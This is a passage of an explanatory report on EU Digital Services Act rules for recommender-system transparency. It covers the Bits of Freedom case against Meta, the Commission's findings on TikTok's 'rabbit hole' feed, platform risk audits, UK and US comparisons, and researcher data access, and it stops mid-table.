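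EU law requires platforms to explain why a user sees each advertisement, but not why they see each ordinary post. Article 26 of the DSA requires platforms to let users access the main reasons for seeing an advertisement directly from the advertisement, in real time (EDPB, 2025). Article 27 requires only a general description for the rest of the feed.

### The published ranking factors

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms, in plain language. They must name the most significant criteria, explain why some matter more than others, and list any options users have to change them. This was an improvement for YouTube users, for example. New America's 2020 report *Why Am I Seeing This?* had criticised the company for naming a few factors, such as likes and viewing history, without ever publishing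 a full account of the important ones.

Like the ranking descriptions for businesses, this description is too general to explain a particular item, and it doesn't have to include the weights either. Suppose a platform truthfully states that viewing time matters more than following. Video A scores 0.2 for viewing time and 0.6 for following, and video B scores 0.5 and 0.1.

| Weights (viewing time, following) | A's score | B's score | Ranks first |
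|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | A |
| 10 and 1 | 2.6 | 5.1 | B |

Both sets of weights fit the published description, so a reader of the terms could not predict the order.

A user can roughly check a factor the platform has published by changing their behaviour and seeing whether the feed changes. This rarely gives a clear answer, because the feed also changes for other reasons. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* found that following accounts and liking videos affected personalisation most, but establishing this took data from many accounts.

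The options for changing a feed are easier to test. In *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) created new TikTok accounts and trained each one on a single topic. The topics included cooking, fitness and sports betting, and each account watched more than 200 videos (Northeastern Global News, 2026). The researchers then used the accounts to signal a loss of interest. TikTok's feed responded, and the most effective explicit signal was a "Not Interested" button, which the researchers thought was hidden in an unintuitive place. But once the signals stopped, the old topic came to dominate many of the feeds again. Because the button's effect can wear off, a user might wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

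### The feed without profiling

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one version that does not use profiling. On Facebook and Instagram, this can be a list of recent posts from accounts the user follows. TikTok offers videos that are popular locally and around the world.

Comparing the two feeds gives a rough idea of what profiling does, but usually more than one thing changes. A user who switches Instagram to a chronological list of followed accounts loses both the ranking and the posts from accounts they don't follow. If only 5 of the first 50 posts are the same, the user can't tell how much of the difference comes from the profile. The chronological feed doesn't show everything available either, since the platform can still remove or demote posts under its rules.

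A platform can also undermine the option by making it hard to find, or by continuing to build the user's profile in the background. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed both problems in guidelines it adopted on 17 September 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) set out what platforms should do when they offer a choice of feeds:

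- present the options equally
- avoid nudging users towards the feed based on profiling
- honour the user's choice
- stop collecting and processing personal data to profile the user while the feed without profiling is on.

The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran reads the 2025 draft as requiring platforms to show both options equally when someone first uses the service. That would rule out, for example, a large button for the personalised feed and a small grey link for the other. The summary of that draft did not include the words about honouring users' choices.

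Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, objected that neither the DSA nor the GDPR requires equal presentation or bans background profiling, and that the draft guidelines would create legal uncertainty. It has a point about the DSA, because Article 38 requires a feed that does not use profiling but does not cover what the platform may collect while the user has that feed on. The EDPB's position has a stronger basis in the GDPR's general rule that companies should collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose. A platform could reply that it needs the data for advertising, or in case the user switches back. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the authorities that wrote them also enforce the GDPR.

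Users who turn profiling off can't see whether it has stopped, but they could look for signs that it hasn't. Someone who had never shown any interest in gardening could watch gardening videos only while profiling was off, then switch the personalised feed back on. If it immediately filled with gardening videos, the platform had probably kept profiling the user. An unchanged feed wouldn't prove that profiling had stopped, because the platform might have stored the data without using it yet.

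### Bits of Freedom's case against Meta

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta shortly before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but users had trouble finding it, and the apps returned to the personalised feed whenever someone reopened them or moved to another section. In its writ, Bits of Freedom argued that the workings of Meta's personalised feeds were largely secret and that users could not understand them. It also argued that public debate suffers when people can't be sure which posts they are seeing and why, according to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026).

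On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled in a fast-track procedure that Meta had broken Articles 27 and 38. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that moving to another part of the app is not a decision to give up the chosen feed, and that having to choose again at every visit wears users down. It ordered Meta to remember users' choice of feed and to make the option easy to find in several places where it was not. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

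Meta replied that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should end after the election. The appeal court gave it until 31 December. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users would not get them until at least mid-March. Meta blamed technical problems.

By the appeal hearing, Meta no longer contested the finding that it had broken the DSA, saying it would pursue that question in separate proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the order on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. The judges thought the old limit was too weak an incentive, because Meta would have reached it in 50 days at €100,000 a day. They rejected a complaint that the small downward arrow marking Instagram's menu of feeds was too obscure, since many apps use the same symbol.

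Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not re-examine the facts. According to Fabbri, a win for Bits of Freedom could influence how courts elsewhere in the EU read the two articles, while a win for Meta could bring back the old design. For now, the order covers only users in the Netherlands.

In August 2026 the group reported that Meta now appeared to comply with every part of the order, although the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so on time. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes how hard it was to check compliance. Meta introduced the changes in stages and often experimented by showing different designs to different groups of users. When a tester saw the wrong design, the group couldn't tell whether the cause was the staged launch,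 an experiment, a bug or a failure to obey the court. It needed help from other users, lawyers, technical experts and consumer organisations.

One person's check isn't enough when only 4% of users have the old design. A user picked at random would have had a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even with 50 randomly chosen testers, the chance that none of them had the old design would have been 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%.

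### Requesting one's own data

The GDPR right that Mekić used against X lets a user get a copy of their data and ask why the company uses it, where it came from and who has received it. The company normally has a month to reply and can't charge for a first copy. Most large platforms also let users download a file of their activity. TikTok's includes a list of the videos a person has watched, with dates and links.

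Such a file can help a user remember what they saw, but it doesn't explain why each video appeared. It normally leaves out the scores and the videos that were considered but not shown. The company can also withhold information if disclosing it would infringe other people's rights, so a user can't obtain a friend's viewing history this way. As Mekić found, the company may claim that some of the data is a trade secret.

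Users can check some of the file's contents themselves. In a 2018 survey, the Pew Research Center asked US Facebook users to open the page where the company listed their presumed interests for advertisers. About three quarters had not known this list existed, and 27% said it did not describe them accurately. To check a viewing history, a user could record their screen for an hour and compare the recording with the file. If the recording shows 100 videos and the file lists 80, the platform may have lost some records, or it may not count videos the user skipped after a second.

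The GDPR's rules on automated decisions, which helped Vandendriessche win against Meta, give a stronger right to an explanation when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the company responsible for the check had to explain, in a way the person could understand, how it had actually used their data to reach the result, and that handing over a formula would not be enough.

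It is unclear whether choosing items for a feed counts as such a decision. The EDPB's guidelines do not rule it out, particularly where the consequences could be serious. Mason Hayes & Curran give job and housing recommendations as examples. Meta considers applying the rule to ordinary recommendations a misuse of it. A user who asks why they never see well-paid jobs therefore has a much stronger case than one who asks why they were shown an entertainment video.

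The right of access may become narrower. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests from people who abuse this right for purposes other than protecting their data. Depending on how courts interpret this wording, companies might refuse people who want their records for a lawsuit or research project.

### What other people are shown

With all four methods, users can learn about their own feeds but not about what anyone else received. Suppose a platform shows an advertisement for a well-paid job to 8,000 men and 2,000 women who are equally qualified. Each of them can open a label that reads "You are over 18 and live in Rotterdam", and the label is true. Someone would have to compare how many men and women saw the advertisement to find the imbalance, because a woman who sees it has no reason to suspect anything and one who doesn't has no label to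 open.

Eslami's participants blamed their friends when Facebook left out posts, and a label on the posts they did receive would not have corrected this mistake. They could have looked for missing posts on a friend's profile, but they would have needed to know whose profile to check. Two people can compare phones to see how their feeds differ, but this wouldn't show which feed is unusual. Finding out what a whole population sees requires many people's records, which researchers obtain by pooling data from volunteers.

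### Whether users want to know

A common objection to all these tools is that few people want or use them, and some evidence supports it. Most of Eslami's participants were content with their feeds even after they learned how Facebook selected the posts. In an experiment during the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months, and these users spent much less time on the apps than those who kept the usual feed. But the researchers assigned the feeds at random, so the result doesn't show which feed people would have chosen. People may also spend less time on an app because they have finished what they came to do.

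In its 2020 public consultation on the future DSA, the European Commission asked whether people could get enough information about why platforms recommended things to them. Ruohonen (2023), in *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, counted 583 answers that the information was insufficient and 58 that it was partly or fully sufficient. Only 641 of the 2,863 responses fell into these two groups, and people who answer a Commission consultation care more about the subject than most users do.

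Many users seem to care about what platforms show them, though they might not read an explanation of it. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2023*, about two thirds of respondents under 35 and more than half of older respondents said they had tried to influence which stories they were shown, for example by following, muting or blocking accounts.

Nobody outside the platforms seems to know how many people use the feed without profiling. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research into, among other things, how often users switch to it. Fabbri also leaves open whether people will use their new controls.

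Even an accurate figure for how often people use a feed without profiling would be hard to interpret if the option was difficult to use. Suppose 30% of users would prefer such a feed, half of them find the setting, and the app resets it so often that they use it in only one session out of three. The platform would record its use in 5% of sessions (0.3 × 0.5 × 1/3). If the app remembered the choice, the figure would rise to 15%, even though users' preferences had not changed. Meta could test this by comparing Dutch users' choices before and after January 2026 with those of users in Belgium, where the court's order does not apply.

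Low uptake also matters less for explanations than for the feed itself. If one user in a thousand checked their labels on a service with 10 million users, 10,000 people would be looking for mistakes. If the platform corrected the mistakes they found, everyone else would benefit, as Dutch users benefited when Bits of Freedom won its case.

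## How a regulator can inspect a recommender system

A regulator can demand a platform's logs, which cover every user's feed. It could use them to detect an imbalance that no user could see from their own feed, such as the one in the job advertisement.

In the EU, the power to inspect recommender systems lies mainly with the European Commission, which supervises how very large platforms handle systemic risks. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires these platforms to assess and reduce such risks, which cover illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, threats to elections and public security, and harm to public health, children or people's physical and mental well-being. Each EU country also has a Digital Services Coordinator, a national authority that supervises smaller services and helps the Commission with its cases.

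### From risk assessment to fine

The table lists the Commission's main tools in the order a case would normally use them, though the Commission can skip some.

| Step | Who produces it | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk assessment | The platform | Which harms the company recognises, how it rates them and what it does about them | The company chooses the evidence |
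| Independent audit | A firm that the platform hires | Whether the company met each of its duties | It covers dozens of duties, so it may say little about the feed |
| Information request | The platform, answering the Commission's questions | Particular documents and figures | Officials have to know what to ask for |
| Explanation of the algorithm | The platform's staff | The system's design, logic and testing | It doesn't show what any group of users saw |
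| Retention order | The Commission | Nothing yet, but it stops the platform deleting evidence | It can't recover what the platform never recorded |
| Inspection | Commission officials and outside experts | Files and systems on the company's premises | It takes many skilled people |
| Preliminary findings | The Commission | The case against the platform | The public sees only a summary |
| Commitments, or a decision and fine | The platform offers commitments; the Commission writes the decision | What the platform must change | Either can take years |

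Risk assessments and audits take place every year, whether or not the Commission suspects anything. The platform rates how likely and how serious each risk is, lists its safeguards and estimates the risk that remains. An audit firm then gives an opinion on every duty, from complaint forms to advertising archives. Under the DSA the platform chooses and pays the auditor, whereas the Media Rating Council chooses the auditors of US television ratings. To limit the conflict of interest, the law bars the firm from accepting a fee that depends on the result and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Platforms publish the risk assessment and the audit report but may remove confidential material, which the Commission still sees.

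After that, the Commission has to ask the platform for information. A platform that gives false, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it. The Commission also ordered X to keep documents about any further changes until the end of the year. Such an order matters because platforms retrain their models often.

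Commitments are a platform's promises, which the Commission makes legally binding. They close a case without a finding that the platform broke the law. TikTok made commitments in August 2024, when it withdrew a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, and in December 2025 over its advertising archive.

### The case against TikTok's For You feed

The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. According to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the Commission announced its fifth set of preliminary findings on 6 November 2026. They concern "rabbit holes", long runs of similar recommendations that a user finds hard to escape. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with one type of video, the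 more of that type the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the subject is, for example, sadness, isolation or body image.

Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that the European Commission obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. Psychiatrists, psychologists and specialists in system design helped it study about 20,000 videos. Investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day". One such video may be harmless, but officials argued that hundreds in a row can damage a person's mental health. An official said the Commission did not need the exact algorithm, which makes sense because the case was mainly about what TikTok showed people, and the videos are evidence of that.

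Outsiders had already found much of this. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, points out that Amnesty International had published two studies of how the feed drew children who watched videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. The Commission could add the company's own documents to this evidence, and it can order changes.

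The Commission preliminarily concluded that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk and that its safeguards did not work. TikTok's system for varying the feed did too little, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Kaplan and her colleagues had found the same weakness in the button with their test accounts. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

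A made-up scoring rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a subject's score is 10 times the share of each video on that subject that the user is likely to watch. A user who can't look away from weight-loss videos watches 90% of each one, and 60% of each cooking video, so the scores are 9 and 6. Pressing "not interested" subtracts 4 points from the weight-loss score, which puts cooking ahead by 6 to 5. If the penalty halves each day, weight loss scores 7 the next day and returns to the top, although the user has not asked for it back.

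The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users explicitly ask for, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie notes that the Commission has not said what the tests should involve. Dropping viewing time would have a drawback, because people watch far more videos than they rate, and a feed based only on explicit choices would have much less data to draw on.

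### Why TikTok's evidence did not answer the question

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report. In the report, TikTok uses the term "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeated viewing can harm people even when every video follows the rules. Its main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which are meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. TikTok rates the risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

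The lower rating was based partly on the number of videos TikTok had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion applies to videos TikTok does not remove. The platform could delete every forbidden video and still show someone a hundred permitted ones about weight loss in an evening. This criticism is Isola's own, and the Commission may have relied on different arguments.

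Isola found other gaps. TikTok does not say how much repetition it tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". It judges its user controls by how many people adopt them, not by whether they change the feed. It also gives one set of ratings to a broad category that includes excessive use and dangerous challenges, so a reader can't tell how much of the risk comes from the recommender system.

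Total impressions would not have settled the matter either. Suppose 100,000 people each see 200 videos a day, and 2% of all the videos shown are about weight loss.

| | Spread evenly | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| People who see any weight-loss videos | 100,000 | 4,000 |
| Weight-loss videos per affected person | 4 | 100 |
| Total impressions of weight-loss videos | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Videos removed for breaking rules | Same | Same |

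In the second column, weight loss fills half of the feed for 4,000 people. Only a count for each user would reveal this. To answer the question, TikTok would have needed to report:

- how many similar videos on sensitive themes individual users received, and for how long, with separate results for minors and adults
- what the feed showed after a user lingered on such a video or pressed "not interested"
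- how these figures differed between users with and without the dispersion safeguard.

TikTok may already have had the data for the last comparison. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death is a strong reason not to repeat such an experiment, but a regulator can still ask for the results of one already run. Suppose that 4,000 out of every 100,000 users in the control group received more than 50 such videos a day, compared with 3,600 out of every 100,000 users with the safeguard. Dispersion would then have prevented only a tenth of the heaviest exposure, and a lower risk rating would be hard to justify on that basis.

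Even these figures would measure exposure rather than harm, since some people who watch many videos about depression may find them comforting or may have searched for them. The DSA requires platforms to assess and reduce risks, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that the feed made a particular person ill. But it would need evidence about harm to decide how much repetition is too much.

### TikTok's reply and what happens next

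TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", said they distorted its "platform’s architecture" and its commitment to safety, and said it gave users "direct and intuitive control", according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. In February, it had called the Commission's findings against features such as infinite scrolling "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

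Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. The public can't examine the Commission's file, although TikTok now can, and the Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. That precaution is sensible, but it means nobody else can repeat the tests.

Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*, writes that the Commission described TikTok as cooperative and wants a solution, not a penalty. A fine can be at most 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, does not publish its revenue, but it reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would make the limit about $11 billion. Actual fines have been much smaller, at €120 million for X, partly over researchers' access to data, and €550 million for the shopping site AliExpress.

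These proceedings have no deadline. More than two and a half years after the case opened, the Commission had not issued a final decision on any part of it, and only the advertising strand had closed. The DSA allows temporary orders when users face serious harm, and the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie suggests that the Commission could have used one here. The Commission has also been investigating rabbit holes on Instagram since May 2024 but has not published any findings on them.

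### How good are the reports and audits?

The reports show what companies are willing to call a risk, and this tends to change when a regulator takes an interest. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (Isola, 2026) compares the reports from 2023 to 2025. TikTok's first list of ten risks did not mention excessive use. It added online well-being in 2024, a few months after the Commission opened its case. Facebook and Instagram still had no separate category for mental well-being in 2025, because Meta said it was relevant to all risks. That may be true, but without a separate category, the reports have no place for evidence about whether the feed itself makes people feel worse.

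By 1 December 2026 companies had published many, but not all, of that year's reports and audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compared their protection of children with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. This is an improvement because readers can measure different platforms against the same text. Snapchat added the risk of criminals recruiting children. Companies also wrote much more about generative AI, and Google added risks such as unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

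The figures are weaker evidence. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all the AI-generated video on the platform. TikTok would have labelled nearly all such videos if there were 80 million, but missed about three quarters if there were 300 million. Scott and Jahangir also warn that the documents do not address whether companies keep people safe.

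A platform can also identify a risk in every report without the risk changing much. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, which had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that Meta had identified this risk, but that it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments. The evidence included Meta's answers to information requests and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators.

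Auditors sometimes disagree with the company that pays them. Pornhub refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The first negative rating had not changed Pornhub's policy. A platform must respond to its auditor's recommendations, but it can decline to follow them if it explains why. The Commission is responsible for enforcement, and it issued preliminary findings against Pornhub in March 2026, according to Germany's coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

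The Pornhub audit was about whether the site had age checks, which an auditor can find out by visiting it. A recommender system is harder to audit, because a company can have a dispersion model, document it thoroughly and still show some users almost nothing but weight-loss videos.

### Testing a feed by risk scenario

Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, saw this problem before the first DSA audits. They warned of "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to make their practices look legitimate, and proposed building each audit around a specific scenario. Their method has four steps:

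1. **Plan.** Learn how the platform works and decide who should take part, such as its developers, independent researchers, lawyers and people the risk affects.
2. **Define the scenario.** Name the person at risk, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider effect.
3. **Measure.** Choose the tests that fit the scenario best.
4. **Evaluate.** Write a report that lets others repeat the work, and recommend changes.

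In their example, the person at risk is a young adult in a personal crisis, and the harm is excessive exposure to posts that describe or show self-harm. The part of the platform involved is the recommender system behind a timeline, and the wider effect is more mental health crises among young adults. This scenario contains a claim that could turn out to be false, whereas "mental well-being" is too vague to test.

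An auditor could test a similar scenario on TikTok with 200 new accounts. Half would watch every sad video to the end, while the other half would watch sad and cheerful videos for equal lengths of time. The auditor would set a failure threshold beforehand, such as sad videos making up more than 20% of the next 500 recommendations. If they made up 45% for the first group and 6% for the second, the feed would fail. The auditor could repeat the test after the platform changed its dispersion model to see whether the change worked, and run it on Instagram to compare the two platforms.

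An auditor would need the platform's logs to count the real people in this position and a survey to learn how they feel, because test accounts cannot show either. Meßmer and Degeling therefore suggest developing several measurements before choosing among them. The auditor also has to decide which part of the service to test. YouTube has at least six features that recommend videos, including the homepage, search and autoplay, and a good result for one reveals little about the others.

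The DSA does not require auditors to use this method. The Commission's investigation of TikTok came closer to the method than TikTok's own report did, because the investigation began with a particular kind of video and a vulnerable group of viewers.

### Do regulators have enough people?

National coordinators do some of the work. In May 2025 the Commission took five countries to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to appoint a coordinator or give it the necessary powers. Liberties, a civil liberties organisation, found that coordinators differ widely in how they account to the public for their work.

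For *DSA implementation in practice* (2026), MedDMO, a Mediterranean network of fact-checkers and researchers, surveyed 14 of the EU's 27 coordinators between 3 June and 15 July. It called the survey exploratory and stressed that the law's daily operation depends on national institutions, resources and coordination. Because only about half of the coordinators took part, the survey can't establish how well equipped they are as a group. Those that didn't take part may also be the ones with the fewest staff.

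The Commission has more resources, and it charges the largest platforms a yearly fee to pay for their supervision. Officials told journalists that they had spent two and a half years building their investigative tools. Even so, they analysed only 20,000 videos, as many as 100 people would see if each watched 200. That is enough to study how the feed reacts to behaviour, but not to estimate how many Europeans are in a rabbit hole. The Commission depends on TikTok's data for that estimate.

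### ChatGPT and rules written for feeds

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because it had passed the DSA's user threshold. Bot Mutiny reports that Reddit and Roblox also came under stricter supervision. The main duties begin four months after designation, so OpenAI has to complete its first risk assessment of ChatGPT in December.

The rules on risk fit generated answers fairly well, since they cover harm from the design or use of a service, whatever form its output takes. The duty to publish the main ranking factors fits less well, because it applies to online platforms, which distribute what their users post, and the DSA treats search engines as a separate category. The law defines a recommender system as one that suggests or prioritises "specific information", including in response to a search. Choosing which web pages to cite matches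 that definition, but writing a new paragraph from those pages matches it less clearly, because the paragraph did not exist until the user asked for it.

Exposure is harder to count when a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. A video has an ID, so a platform can look up everyone who received it. But two people who ask ChatGPT about the same election may get the same false claim in entirely different sentences. To find out how many people saw the claim, OpenAI would have to search private conversations for any wording of it, which is less reliable and more intrusive than counting impressions.

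An auditor can still test a system from outside by asking it questions. NPR, the US public broadcaster, asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the US House of Representatives. In about half of the responses, ChatGPT cited a network of sites made to look like local news outlets, according to Bot Mutiny. A few questions are enough to find a problem that common, but rarer problems take many more. If 2% of answers to a question contain a false claim, an auditor who asks it ten times has an 18% chance of seeing the claim, and one who asks it 100 times has an 87% chance. These figures assume that the auditor words questions as ordinary users do, but only OpenAI knows what those users ask.

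### The UK and the United States

In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 gives Ofcom powers that in some ways go further than the Commission's. Ofcom can demand information, enter premises and interview staff. It can also require a company to test its algorithms while officials watch remotely. A company may have to name a senior manager responsible for its answer, and that manager can face prosecution if the company does not comply. The largest fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom has used these powers against small companies too. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests.

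Ofcom can also order a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert. The company pays, but Ofcom chooses or approves the expert, which avoids the main weakness of DSA audits. However, the UK law is narrower than the DSA because its safety duties mostly concern illegal content and harm to children. Ofcom could therefore more easily investigate a rabbit hole that affects teenagers than one that affects vulnerable adults.

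The United States has no general law that requires platforms to assess the risks of their recommender systems or have them audited. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to answer questions for a study. In December 2020 it ordered nine social media and video companies to answer questions, including some about their algorithms. It published its staff's report in September 2024, by which time some of the answers described systems that no longer existed.

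US officials often learn more from lawsuits, because a court can make a company hand over internal documents. How much they learn depends on what a state accuses the company of and whether the case settles. TikTok recently settled with Alabama, but Commission officials told journalists that the settlement did not address the recommender system in as much depth as their own case. Congress could pass a broader law, but constitutional protection for free speech would limit what that law could require.

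### What banks have that platforms still lack

Regulators oversee banks through disclosure duties, independent audits and stress tests. In 2017, Bodo and his colleagues expected platforms to face none of these. The EU now has disclosure duties and independent audits for platforms, but still lacks stress tests.

| Tool | Banks | Very large platforms in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure required by law | Accounts and measures of risk in standard formats | Risk reports, ranking factors and advertising archives, with few standard figures |
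| Independent audit | Yearly, under detailed accounting standards | Yearly, with no agreed test for a recommender system |
| Stress test | Supervisors set a common scenario and publish results for each bank | No regular equivalent |

In a bank stress test, supervisors invent a crisis, such as a deep recession combined with a fall in house prices. Every bank calculates its losses under the same assumptions, and supervisors check the results. In a platform's risk assessment, by contrast, the company chooses its own scenarios and measures. Regulators have also called some election exercises stress tests. Germany's coordinator held one with large platforms in January 2025, before the federal election, to rehearse their responses to invented incidents. The exercise tested the companies' procedures but did not examine what their feeds would show voters.

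A real stress test could use Meßmer and Degeling's scenarios. The Commission would give TikTok, Instagram and YouTube the same simulated teenager, the same sensitive subjects and the same number of videos, and publish the results side by side. Platforms might learn to detect the test accounts and show them safer videos, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests, so the Commission would have to vary the details and compare the results with real users' logs. It would also have to decide what counts as a bad result. Bank supervisors can compare losses in euros with a bank's capital, but there is no agreed limit yet on how many similar videos in a row are too many.

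## Getting platform data for independent research

Regulators keep most of what platforms tell them confidential, so anyone else who wants to study a feed needs their own data. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get it from very large platforms and search engines, both only for research on systemic risks in the EU. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply to the platform for data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts and their view counts. Under Article 40(4), a national Digital Services Coordinator requests non-public data from the platform for a vetted researcher. Platforms must also publish advertising repositories, searchable archives of the advertisements they have shown.

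| Route | Who can use it | Who decides | What it can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising repository | Anyone | Nobody | Each advertisement, who paid and how many people it reached | Ordinary posts |
| Public data, Article 40(12) | Researchers without commercial interests | The platform | Public posts and their counts | Who was shown each post |
| Non-public data, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers at research organisations | The coordinator in the platform's home country | Individual exposure, experiments and moderation records | Anything the platform didn't record |

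The best data source depends on the research question. An advertising repository is the obvious place to find out who paid for election advertising. Public data can show how many posts about a candidate exist and how many views they have, but researchers need non-public data to find out whether the platform showed those posts mainly to first-time voters.

Before applying for non-public data, a researcher should check whether public data would be enough. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, requires this check in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, and an applicant who wants data available elsewhere must explain why the other source isn't good enough. A careful test of a platform's public research tool can supply that explanation.

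### Public data after Twitter's free interface and CrowdTangle

Researchers used to get much of this data without invoking any law. Twitter, now X, offered academics a free API, which let their software request data in bulk. Meta's CrowdTangle let journalists and academics search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see how much attention those posts received. X withdrew its free research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X directed researchers it had turned down to its paid services, where the tier equivalent to its research access cost at least $5,000 a month.

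Most platforms now meet their Article 40(12) duty through their own research tools, such as the Meta Content Library and TikTok's Research API. Each platform designs its own application form and decides who gets access. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin tracks the outcomes of applications, and Bruns (2026), in *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*, reports that X rejected about three quarters of them while TikTok approved about three quarters. The tracker relies on researchers to report their own cases, and those with a complaint may be more likely to report.

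A platform that approves researchers' access to its data may also supervise their work. TikTok offers researchers outside universities a "virtual computing environment", where they write their analysis on the company's system. According to *TikTok's Research API* (2025), the company can monitor everything they do there, and its employees check the results of larger queries before releasing them. A group investigating TikTok would therefore reveal its line of enquiry to the company long before publication.

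### Advertising repositories

Article 39 of the DSA requires very large platforms to keep each advertisement in a public repository until a year after they last showed it. Each entry must include the advertisement, on whose behalf it was shown, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and the total number of people it reached. No other part of the DSA requires platforms to publish reach figures for individual items.

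Those figures can hide an imbalance that the platform's own system created. For the job advertisement that a platform showed to 8,000 men and 2,000 women, the repository would give a reach of 10,000. It would have to give the split between men and women only if the advertiser had targeted them separately.

Advertising repositories can also contain errors. Bellissens (2026) notes in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* that some of the information in X's repository was incorrect. Researchers complained that TikTok's repository was hard to use and left out important details. TikTok promised to show each advertisement in full, including the web addresses it links to, and to update the repository faster, in commitments that the Commission made binding in December 2025 (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency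 under the Digital Services Act*). The web addresses matter because a scam advertisement can look harmless until someone follows the link.

Some companies have resisted publishing a repository. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that Amazon won a temporary court order delaying the duty to publish one, but that the EU's Court of Justice overturned the order and the courts refused similar requests from pornography sites.

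### A vetted application, step by step

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect in October 2025, sets the rules for non-public data. It gives examples of data that researchers may request, including what individual users were shown, the data used to personalise recommendations, the results of experiments with new features and the change logs of moderation systems. A researcher who obtained all of these could answer most of the questions about a feed that its users and producers can't.

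Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold. An applicant can ask for data that isn't listed, since the regulation doesn't require catalogues to be complete. The table gives the later stages, including the time limits in the DSA itself.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
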